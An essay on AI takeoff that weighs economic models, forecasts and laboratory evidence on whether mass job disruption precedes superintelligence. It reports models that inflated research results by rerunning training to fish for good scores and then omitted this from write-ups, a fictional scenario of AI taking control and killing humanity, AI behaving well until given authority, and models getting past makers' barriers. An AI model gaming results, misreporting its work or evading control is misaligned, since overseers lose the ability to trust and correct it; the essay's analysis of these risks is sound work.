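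### Investment and the cost of building quickly

Davidson had to assume how fast spending on AI would rise once its value became obvious. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, calculates this instead. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary buildings and machines, computing and AI research, aiming to maximize the value of people's consumption over their lifetimes. More computing lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing.

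Adjustment costs stop the planner from building everything at once. The faster firms try to add data centres, the more each one costs, because suppliers of chips and power equipment can't expand quickly. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), applies such costs to ordinary capital as well. It also considers two extremes, in which the workers whom AI replaces either all move smoothly to tasks that AI can't yet do or never work again.

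In GATE, investment in computing can exceed a tenth of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI published the model. Most of this investment comes before AI produces much. It could disrupt an economy before AI can do anyone's job, by drawing builders, electricity and savings to data centres and away from houses and ordinary factories. Gates, Chace, Hammond and Leicht don't discuss this kind of disruption.

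Growth also speeds up long before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in their model may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. That is fast enough for Christiano's four-year doubling if it lasts. They then added three pessimistic assumptions: investors were unsure how much AI could automate, developers captured only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

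These results support Christiano's view, but GATE could hardly have supported Yudkowsky's, because it excludes two of the main ways superintelligence could arrive while growth was still ordinary. It does not model the slow spread of new technology through firms, and it does not allow a software intelligence explosion (accelerating progress from AI improving AI software) without explosive growth across the whole economy.

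The model also assumes that AI can do physical work without robots. With its default settings, it put the best investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. It also predicted world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. They treat GATE as a guide to how investment and automation affect each other, and it is more useful for that than for predicting dates.

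### Progress in the physical world

People who agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree about what happens next. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence that these differences explain much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. Many people who aren't very worried about the risk have come to expect AGI soon, but they expect it to take a very long time to transform the physical world.

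Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. If AI took over all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in those fields in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year.

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first spend some months improving its own software, while physical technology changed little. Then, in weeks or months, it would invent things that would have taken people centuries. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI can't improve itself so quickly until machines can also do the physical work behind it, such as making chips. They expect this to take years, and think AI would visibly change the physical world before it could fully replace scientists. Sceptics expect AI to speed up research only a little,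 or just to keep it from slowing down.

The time between the two stages matters a great deal for whether one country could dominate the rest. If AI produced ten years of progress in each calendar year, a country six months ahead in AI would gain a five-year lead in weapons technology. At 200 years of progress per calendar year, its lead would be 100 years.

The length of the gap also affects which workers could lose their jobs to AI before superintelligence arrived. If the gap is long, robots could be taking manual jobs by then, which fits the two-stage account well. If it is short, office workers might have lost their jobs, but plumbers could still have work.

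Cotra adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something milder by it than others do. They date the start of takeoff earlier, so their takeoff looks longer. Wilbin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, quotes her as giving "a pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will have changed as much as it has since people were hunter-gatherers. She compares this to 10,000 years of progress, which would average about 400 years per calendar year.

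### Recent forecasts

Most recent forecasts date a single milestone, so they don't show how long the gap between the two stages will be. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also forecasts an interval. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the time from an "automated coder", AI that fully automates coding, to superintelligence. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

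In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project shortened its forecasts slightly again later in the year.

Such dates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one setting in the AI Futures Model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting determines whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially. METR's own model predicts when AI will have automated nearly all AI research, but not how much later superintelligence would arrive. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent, about twice the author's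 earlier estimate.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for a much broader milestone, the point at which AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047.

| Forecast | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Estimate |
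|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles over four years | World output doubles in one year | Years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily do all of them | Median of 3 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Less than a year |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI smarter than the top geniuses in most fields | Median of 4 years |
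| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Starts in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| METR, 2026 | None | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | None | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 to 2050 |

The 2028 and 2047 dates come from people who disagree about how fast AI is improving, so the 19-year difference doesn't show how much sooner programmers will lose their jobs than other professionals. Anyone who expects an automated coder in 2028 probably expects AI to beat other professionals well before 2047, and a forecaster who says 2047 may not expect an automated coder for another decade or more.

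An automated coder is also a poor marker for the start of economic disruption. Many programmers could lose their jobs before it arrives, since firms can cut some programmers long before they would give up all of them. Or AI might reach that level inside one company while most other firms have hardly changed how they work.

Even so, later dates suggest a longer gap if Davidson is right that takeoff takes longer when AGI is harder to build. The panel's dates would then leave the most time for economic disruption before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo's the least. People who think superintelligence is close would therefore have the least reason to expect a long first stage that warns everyone else.

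## What changes if AI research is automated before other work

The first stage would also be short if AI companies automated their own research before most other firms had adopted AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. If that worked well enough, superintelligence could arrive while most accountants and shop managers were still learning to use the previous year's AI.

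### Why AI companies might automate themselves first

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin gave Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, the main reasons AI research might be automated before other work. AI companies understand their own work better than anyone else's. Their researchers are among the best-paid office workers in the world, so an AI that could replace them would be worth a lot. The companies' leaders also believe that automated research would set off an intelligence explosion, so they care about it far more than about automating consultants' reports.

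Greenblatt added that a shortage of compute could hold everyone else back. He guessed that OpenAI used about a quarter of its compute to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for big training runs. Once AI could do research, he imagined a company using a fifth of its compute to run AI researchers, three fifths for their experiments, a fifth for training and none to serve customers. In practice he expected some customers to remain, perhaps firms like the trading company Jane Street, but at much higher prices. A software firm that had replaced some of its programmers with AI might even have to hire people again. He didn't expect automation to reverse, but he thought it could stall.

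If he is right, automating AI research would bring dangerous AI sooner and delay affordable AI for ordinary firms. He was describing a world in which AI improves quickly and chips are scarce. With another ten years, manufacturers could build enough chips for both research and ordinary firms.

### When progress speeds up

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research. If the company doubles the efficiency of its software, it can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling requires more research than the last.

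Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. It therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If r is greater than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the result is a software intelligence explosion. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if r is less than 1, it slows down. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

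| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 22 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 29 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Fifth | 39 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| All five | About 10 years | 5 years | Under 3 years |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last. At r = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 41 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the doublings would have to stop before then, but software might first become thousands of times more efficient.

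The initial speed of progress matters as much as r. If automation suddenly gave the company ten times as much research effort, all the times in the table would be a tenth as long. Even at r = 0.7, software would then become 32 times as efficient in about a year. Progress would slow throughout, so this wouldn't count as an explosion, but the rest of the economy would have very little time to change.

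### Experiments, missing skills and training time

Automated researchers would have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, an even larger share than Greenblatt guessed. If AI suddenly produced a hundred times as many ideas, OpenAI could still test only as many as before, though better researchers would choose better experiments.

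How much this would slow things down depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett draw a comparison with American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If thinking and experiments were equally important and had the same elasticity, unlimited thinking could make research only about five times as fast. They conclude that a software explosion would then end before efficiency had improved tenfold. However, factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the one direct attempt to estimate the elasticity in AI research as inconclusive.

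AI may also be unable to do some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formula for the most research a laboratory could do if it had unlimited AI workers but needed people for the tasks AI could not do. With the paper's elasticity of 0.61, AI that could do half of the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, while AI that could do nine tenths of them could raise it up to about 370-fold. People would therefore be a serious bottleneck at first, but a much less serious one well before AI could do every task.

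Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, which would produce spurts of progress that fade. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If two necessary steps use the same amount of computing, cutting one to zero only halves the total.

A new algorithm also does little for an AI's abilities until somebody trains a model with it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time it takes to get from one AI to the better one it helps to build. He shows that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero. In the example with r = 2, the eighth doubling would take about a month. If a company needed three months to train and test each model, it couldn't keep up that pace through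 a series of small improvements.

Even if training time limits AI to a few generations a year, each generation could be a larger improvement. Four generations in a year, each ten times as efficient as the last, would produce a 10,000-fold improvement, which is the gap in effective compute that Davidson put between economically important AI and AGI. Ord makes a similar point when he describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Training time rules out infinite growth, but it gives much less assurance that the first stage will be long.

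### What the 2026 models find

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, who also wrote *Supercharging AI*, had published a formal model in April in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They find that software need not drive the acceleration alone, because advances in one field of research help others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which could happen even if r for software were below 1.

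One simulation combines full automation of software research with only 5 percent automation in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity, the point where the mathematics gives an infinite value, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Most people could still have their jobs when such a process began. The disruption would then come during the acceleration, and six years is long enough for much of it to happen.

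Ord thinks a singularity is somewhat less likely than equations of this kind suggest, because they leave out the generation time. But he also thinks that many of them understate what AI could do. They treat progress as a growing number of equally capable AI workers, which he calls a "labour explosion", when AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity. In the simple case above, an r of 2 corresponds to 1.5 in his equation.)

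Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the feedback is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress will sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent. They report that this figure has been rising, so an acceleration could begin soon. The estimate relies on AI engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may overstate the benefit.

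The distinction between narrow and broad abilities affects which of the two stages comes first. AI needs only the abilities that help with AI research to speed up that research, so it could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at programming and mathematics, without improving nearly as much at other work. Economic growth might hardly change. But an AI that was superhuman only at making software more efficient couldn't take over a country. This kind of acceleration would bring on the second stage first only if it also produced dangerous abilities, such as planning or persuasion, sooner than the abilities most employers want.

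Tadepalli estimates r directly, but splits it into efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, and capability, which determines which tasks they can do. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, a company would have a vast number of mediocre researchers, and Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The company would have to divide its chips among more and more tasks if only capability improved.

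He estimates r at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are above 1, but their ranges of uncertainty are wide, with the one for efficiency running from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from how fast AI is becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

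An explosion with an r of 1.07 would also be very slow. By the simple formula above, each doubling would take only about 4 percent less time than the last. If the first took 12 months, all the doublings together would take more than 22 years, which is long enough for almost any version of the first stage. The explosion would cut that stage short only if the first doubling were much faster.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. It estimates only whether AI thinking could replace human thinking fast enough, so the chance of an explosion is lower than 49 percent if those shortages matter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give another reason for caution. They trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times as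 efficient and better model design 3.7 times. An AI that invented better model designs would therefore be speeding up the smaller source of progress. But AI can also help to clean and select data, and the results may not hold for the largest models.

| Model | Condition for acceleration | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, April | Feedback from research and investment outweighs diminishing returns | Singularity within six years in one simulation |
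| Ord, August | For a singularity, generation time must fall towards zero | Singularity less likely than standard equations suggest |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September | Each point of capability adds 15% to research productivity | About 9%, but rising |
| Tadepalli, October | r above 1 for both efficiency and capability | 1.07 and 3.45, with an explosion in 49% of simulations |

### The order of events in AI 2027

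*AI 2027* illustrates this mechanism with a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, AI assistants help its researchers improve algorithms 50 percent faster. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any person, and by September it has one that is also better at research. The September AI improves algorithms about 50 times as fast as people could alone, and OpenBrain has superintelligence within months.

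In the darker ending, most of the job losses come after people have unknowingly lost control, while AI runs a booming economy and most people are fairly content. The AI then kills everyone in mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* recounts. The story therefore has only a small first stage, which mostly affects programmers, and mass unemployment comes too late to be a useful warning.

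The scenario's dates have since moved in both directions. One update put autonomous programming by AI in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and gave no date for human extinction. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. In early 2026 he and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project explained that it had included results from newer models and now thought the length of the tasks AI could do was doubling faster than every five and a half months. These revisions change how much time the rest of the economy has to adopt AI, but in the forecasts AI still automates programming and AI research before superintelligence arrives.

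### The case for broad automation first

Erdil and Barnett instead expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. They also expect most of its economic value to come from those jobs.

They argue partly that research contributes less to growth than people think. They estimate that public and private research produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half came from investment in buildings, machines and other capital, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. American firms and governments also spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. An AI that could do any job would therefore be worth far more doing other work than doing research.

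Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 listed tasks that medical scientists do. Of the five most important tasks, it was enough only for standardising drug doses and manufacturing methods. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do all these tasks would already be able to do many jobs that are more routine. Erdil and Barnett therefore predict several "highly disruptive waves of automation" before AI brings explosive growth.

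This is probably the best economic argument for the two-stage picture, but it doesn't show that AI research will be automated late. AI researchers work at computers and don't have to do physical lab work. AI companies also decide how to use their own chips, so the use worth most to the economy need not come first. A company might choose automating research over selling automated bookkeeping if the research could put it a year ahead of its rivals, even if bookkeeping were worth more to the economy.

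The most economically valuable use of AI is not necessarily the most dangerous. Research accounts for a small share of national income, and weapons research for an even smaller share, but a country that suddenly became much better at weapons research could dominate its neighbours while most of its people still had their old jobs.

Erdil and Barnett recognise that AI research could be a special case. They report that if research required only thinking, a software explosion would be about as likely as not, which is close to Tadepalli's result. They consider an explosion unlikely mainly because they expect compute for experiments to be scarce. They also point out that programmers' tools had improved for decades without causing an explosion in research. This argument was more persuasive before AI could do much of the programming by itself.

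Evidence from current models partly supports each side. Their success in mathematics fits poorly with the idea that routine office work will be automated first. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Epoch AI is a research group, so the models also fell short at some of the work that surrounds research.

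### Evidence from the laboratories

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, which could be biased. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments should rethink any plans that assume slow progress. Claude could soon pass half on Anthropic's measure, but leading a project under supervision falls short of automating it.

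AI can do a large share of the work without making research much faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of new code. The company thought its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Programming is only part of research, which helps explain the difference. If it took up 40 percent of researchers' time and AI made it instantaneous, the other 60 percent would remain, and research would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

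AI is also getting better at some of the remaining work. Anthropic compared Claude with its own researchers on deciding what to do next at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the laboratory's internal measure of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its top executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according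 to The News International. Both statements can be true because the term is used loosely. Ord, for example, applies it even where people still do almost all the work. The October report is the better evidence because it included measurements, but Google DeepMind may have changed a good deal in the weeks between the two statements.

In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. At the new rate, nine months bring as much improvement as five years would have at the old rate.

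AI systems doing research might have made the loss fall faster, but a more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have trained several bigger models in quick succession, using ideas people already had. If gw is right, the loss should go back to falling more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, whereas it should keep falling fast if AI is responsible.

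Another sceptic, nostalgebraist, looks at test scores instead in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first change, which coincided with the arrival of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from this training later. Epoch AI adds that one of its four measures showed no acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, perhaps because companies had not focused their training on that kind of test.

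Reinforcement learning can't explain OpenAI's loss figures, though. It happens after pretraining, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The two accelerations therefore probably need separate explanations, and each has a plausible one that doesn't involve AI doing the research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and asked them to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, and Fable's brought no real improvement.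 Two newer models that already knew of the human method still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

This is good evidence that AI could not yet run the whole research loop by itself, but it covers only one problem, and companies have released better models since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

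Sol and Fable also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their reasoning showed that they knew the repeats would have this effect. Fable described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them and Sol's left them out. As long as models do this, people have to check every result, which limits how much faster research can go. A company in a close race could go faster by checking less, but it would then know less about the AI it was building.

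## Accounts that reject the division into two stages

Some critics think most of the forecasts and models so far address the wrong question by estimating how long people will have before superintelligence arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with no distinct second stage at the end. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people could lose control of the world in much the same way as they lose their jobs, because AI outcompetes them, so the loss of control may not be a separate event.

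### Speed limits on methods, products and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, with effects that depend mostly on how people adopt it. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish three processes, each with its own speed limit: inventing new methods, such as large language models; developing products that use them; and people and firms deciding to change how they work.

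Kapoor and Narayanan rely least on the limit on how fast methods improve. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, so many more papers need not mean faster progress. But Kapoor and Narayanan think their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Products take longer because AI has to learn from real-world use, where mistakes can have serious consequences. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only as far as was safe. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately at each firm.

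Adoption is slower still where errors can hurt people. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool to predict sepsis, which did well in the company's own tests but later missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

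People are slow to change their habits even when little is at stake. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Organisations can be slower than individuals. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line, and air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

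Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect a long economic lag, with harm during it, including heavy job losses in particular occupations. In 2025 they noted that copywriters and translators had already lost work. But tasks become cheap when machines take them over, and they expect people to move to work that is still scarce. Increasingly, that would be telling AI what to do and checking that it has done it.

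### Weak links

Charles Jones's weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest of production, give an economic reason to expect slow change even where firms adopt AI quickly. The arithmetic is simple if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in the earlier example of office and hands-on work. Suppose AI provides unlimited free output of tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nobody changes jobs. Total output is then multiplied by

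1 / (1 − s)

| Share of the economy that AI makes free and unlimited | Rise in total output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

If programming were 2 percent of the economy, an infinitely good AI programmer would make the economy about 2 percent bigger, not counting any inventions it led to. The gains become enormous only when AI can do nearly everything, so weak links delay explosive growth but don't rule it out. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up growth over many decades.

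Weak links hold back output much more than they protect people from danger. A car factory stops if any essential part is missing, but a hacker needs only one way into a network. Weak links also don't guarantee a mild first stage, since the office workers in the earlier example end up earning nothing. Jones himself has argued for spending heavily to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI.

### Whether superintelligence makes sense

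A long economic lag doesn't rule out a second stage. If AI able to take control arrived on schedule while firms were still slow to adopt AI, the danger would come before the economic disruption. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore need a separate argument that AI will not take control at all to support their conclusion.

Kapoor and Narayanan first argue against the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will pass people and keep going. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically similar to people before technology, but they can alter the climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan see AI as one more such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can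 stop capable AI from becoming powerful.

They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Fast calculation helps in chess, but they think good human teams already forecast almost as well as the randomness of events allows. The prediction about persuasion matters a good deal here because several of the ways Kokotajlo thought AI might take over depend on persuasion.

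Kapoor and Narayanan hold that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real tasks. The theorems AI has since proved count against this view, though they did allow for exceptions, and proving a theorem gives no one power over other people. A more serious difficulty is that people who use AI are not always in charge in any useful sense. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that in chess, a person working with an AI can hardly do better than play the move it suggests. If running a company became like that, the chief executive might keep the title but approve decisions she could not judge.

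They think control is easier than this suggests, because engineers have many options between trusting an AI completely and checking everything it does. They can audit it before use, monitor it, give it access only to what it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Firms also give machines more responsibility slowly. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, the firm would stop using it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

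Kapoor and Narayanan's account has an obvious gap, which is that an AI might behave well only until it is given more authority. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and one that AI can also help to detect. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that models can already get past barriers their makers put up. It was also a small enough failure to learn from, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect engineers to improve control by learning from such failures.

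### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly propose resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, in contrast to nonproliferation, which tries to keep the most capable AI in a few hands. An AI writing a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud, so they would put the defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. Laboratories that make DNA to order could screen orders more carefully, and governments could help hospitals, schools and power companies find security flaws in their networks.

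In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation would delay the spread of advanced AI by only a few months, because freely downloadable models follow closely behind the best ones. The core techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. To delay the spread longer, a government would have to license models and restrict research, and this effort would be wasted if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

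Resilience would help against ordinary criminals whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, which is a strong point in its favour. Some ways of building it, such as better email filters, are safe either way, but others are safe only if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about AI. They admit that encouraging open models, which would spread power more widely, could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

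### Users who don't wait

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praises their essay but doubts that AI's dangers are normal. He agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but he is much more worried about new abilities that surprise even the companies that build the models, especially in hacking and biology.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied that they had never relied on slow adoption to deal with criminals, who can attack people without first reorganising a company. They rely instead on defenders having the advantage against misuse. The guide likewise notes that people can accept the argument about jobs and reject the one about safety, or the reverse. The clarification is helpful, but it means that slow adoption adds very little to the case against a second stage.

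AI companies don't have to wait for cautious customers either. A shortage of chips for experiments may still limit them, but they can change their procedures in a week, and no law requires a licensed human to write their code. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even AI that improves itself would not become superintelligent, because the important obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside its technical design. That is convincing for a drug that needs years of trials or a robot that needs a factory, but much less so for hacking, where an AI can do most of the work on a computer. In a footnote, they say they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI does improve itself in this way.

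Governments are the other hard case. Unlike a hospital, which gets sued if it adopts a bad AI too early, an army may lose a war if it adopts a good one too late. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan exclude military AI from their essay because they think it needs a separate, deeper analysis. That is reasonable for an essay on the economy, but armed forces are the users most likely to connect AI to weapons.

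*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The reply is right that continuity doesn't follow from a gradual start, which would also fit the two-stage account.

Since 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor have paid more attention to self-improving AI. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible one. He also said that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study the prospects for self-improvement and the speed of adoption. They still expect human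 and organisational change to set the pace.

Kapoor and Narayanan keep a slower version of the first stage, in which AI puts some people out of work and increases inequality over decades. They write that they do not know what comes after the world they describe, and compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. Nearly all of this is compatible with a two-stage account that expects superintelligence in 2090, but not with one that expects it in 2030.

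### Losing work and losing power

*AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026) starts from a common argument for expecting human extinction. On this argument, people will build AI that does everything better than they do, turn it into independent agents, and fail to give those agents the right goals. The agents will then get the resources and influence that people would otherwise have had.

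Killing everyone would be one way to do that, but Grace calls it a "pretty wild corner case". People normally get what they want by earning wages, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Grace thinks an AI that beats them at every job will probably beat them at investing and politics too. People would then keep only the power that AI chose to give them, so their future would depend on whether it cared about them.

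Commenters objected that total unemployment would not kill anyone by itself. Even if one person owned all the AI and abolished every benefit, they argued, that person's family would still have food. If an AI launched nuclear weapons, the weapons rather than unemployment would cause the deaths, and some commenters thought Grace was treating this second disaster as part of the first without acknowledging it.

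She already grants most of this in her essay. If people lost only their jobs, she writes, the result would be an "excruciating upheaval" but probably not extinction. She treats unemployment as the most visible part of a wider loss, and accepts that either disaster could happen without the other. But she claims that in many likely futures, AI that is more capable than people and has different goals would cause both.

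That is plausible, but it applies only to AI that is better than people at nearly everything. A program that replaces ten bookkeepers does not seek political power or buy land. Grace's argument is therefore compatible with an earlier period in which limited AI takes particular jobs. Grace also assumes that AI has goals of its own, while many people who worry about job loss expect AI to do what its owners tell it.

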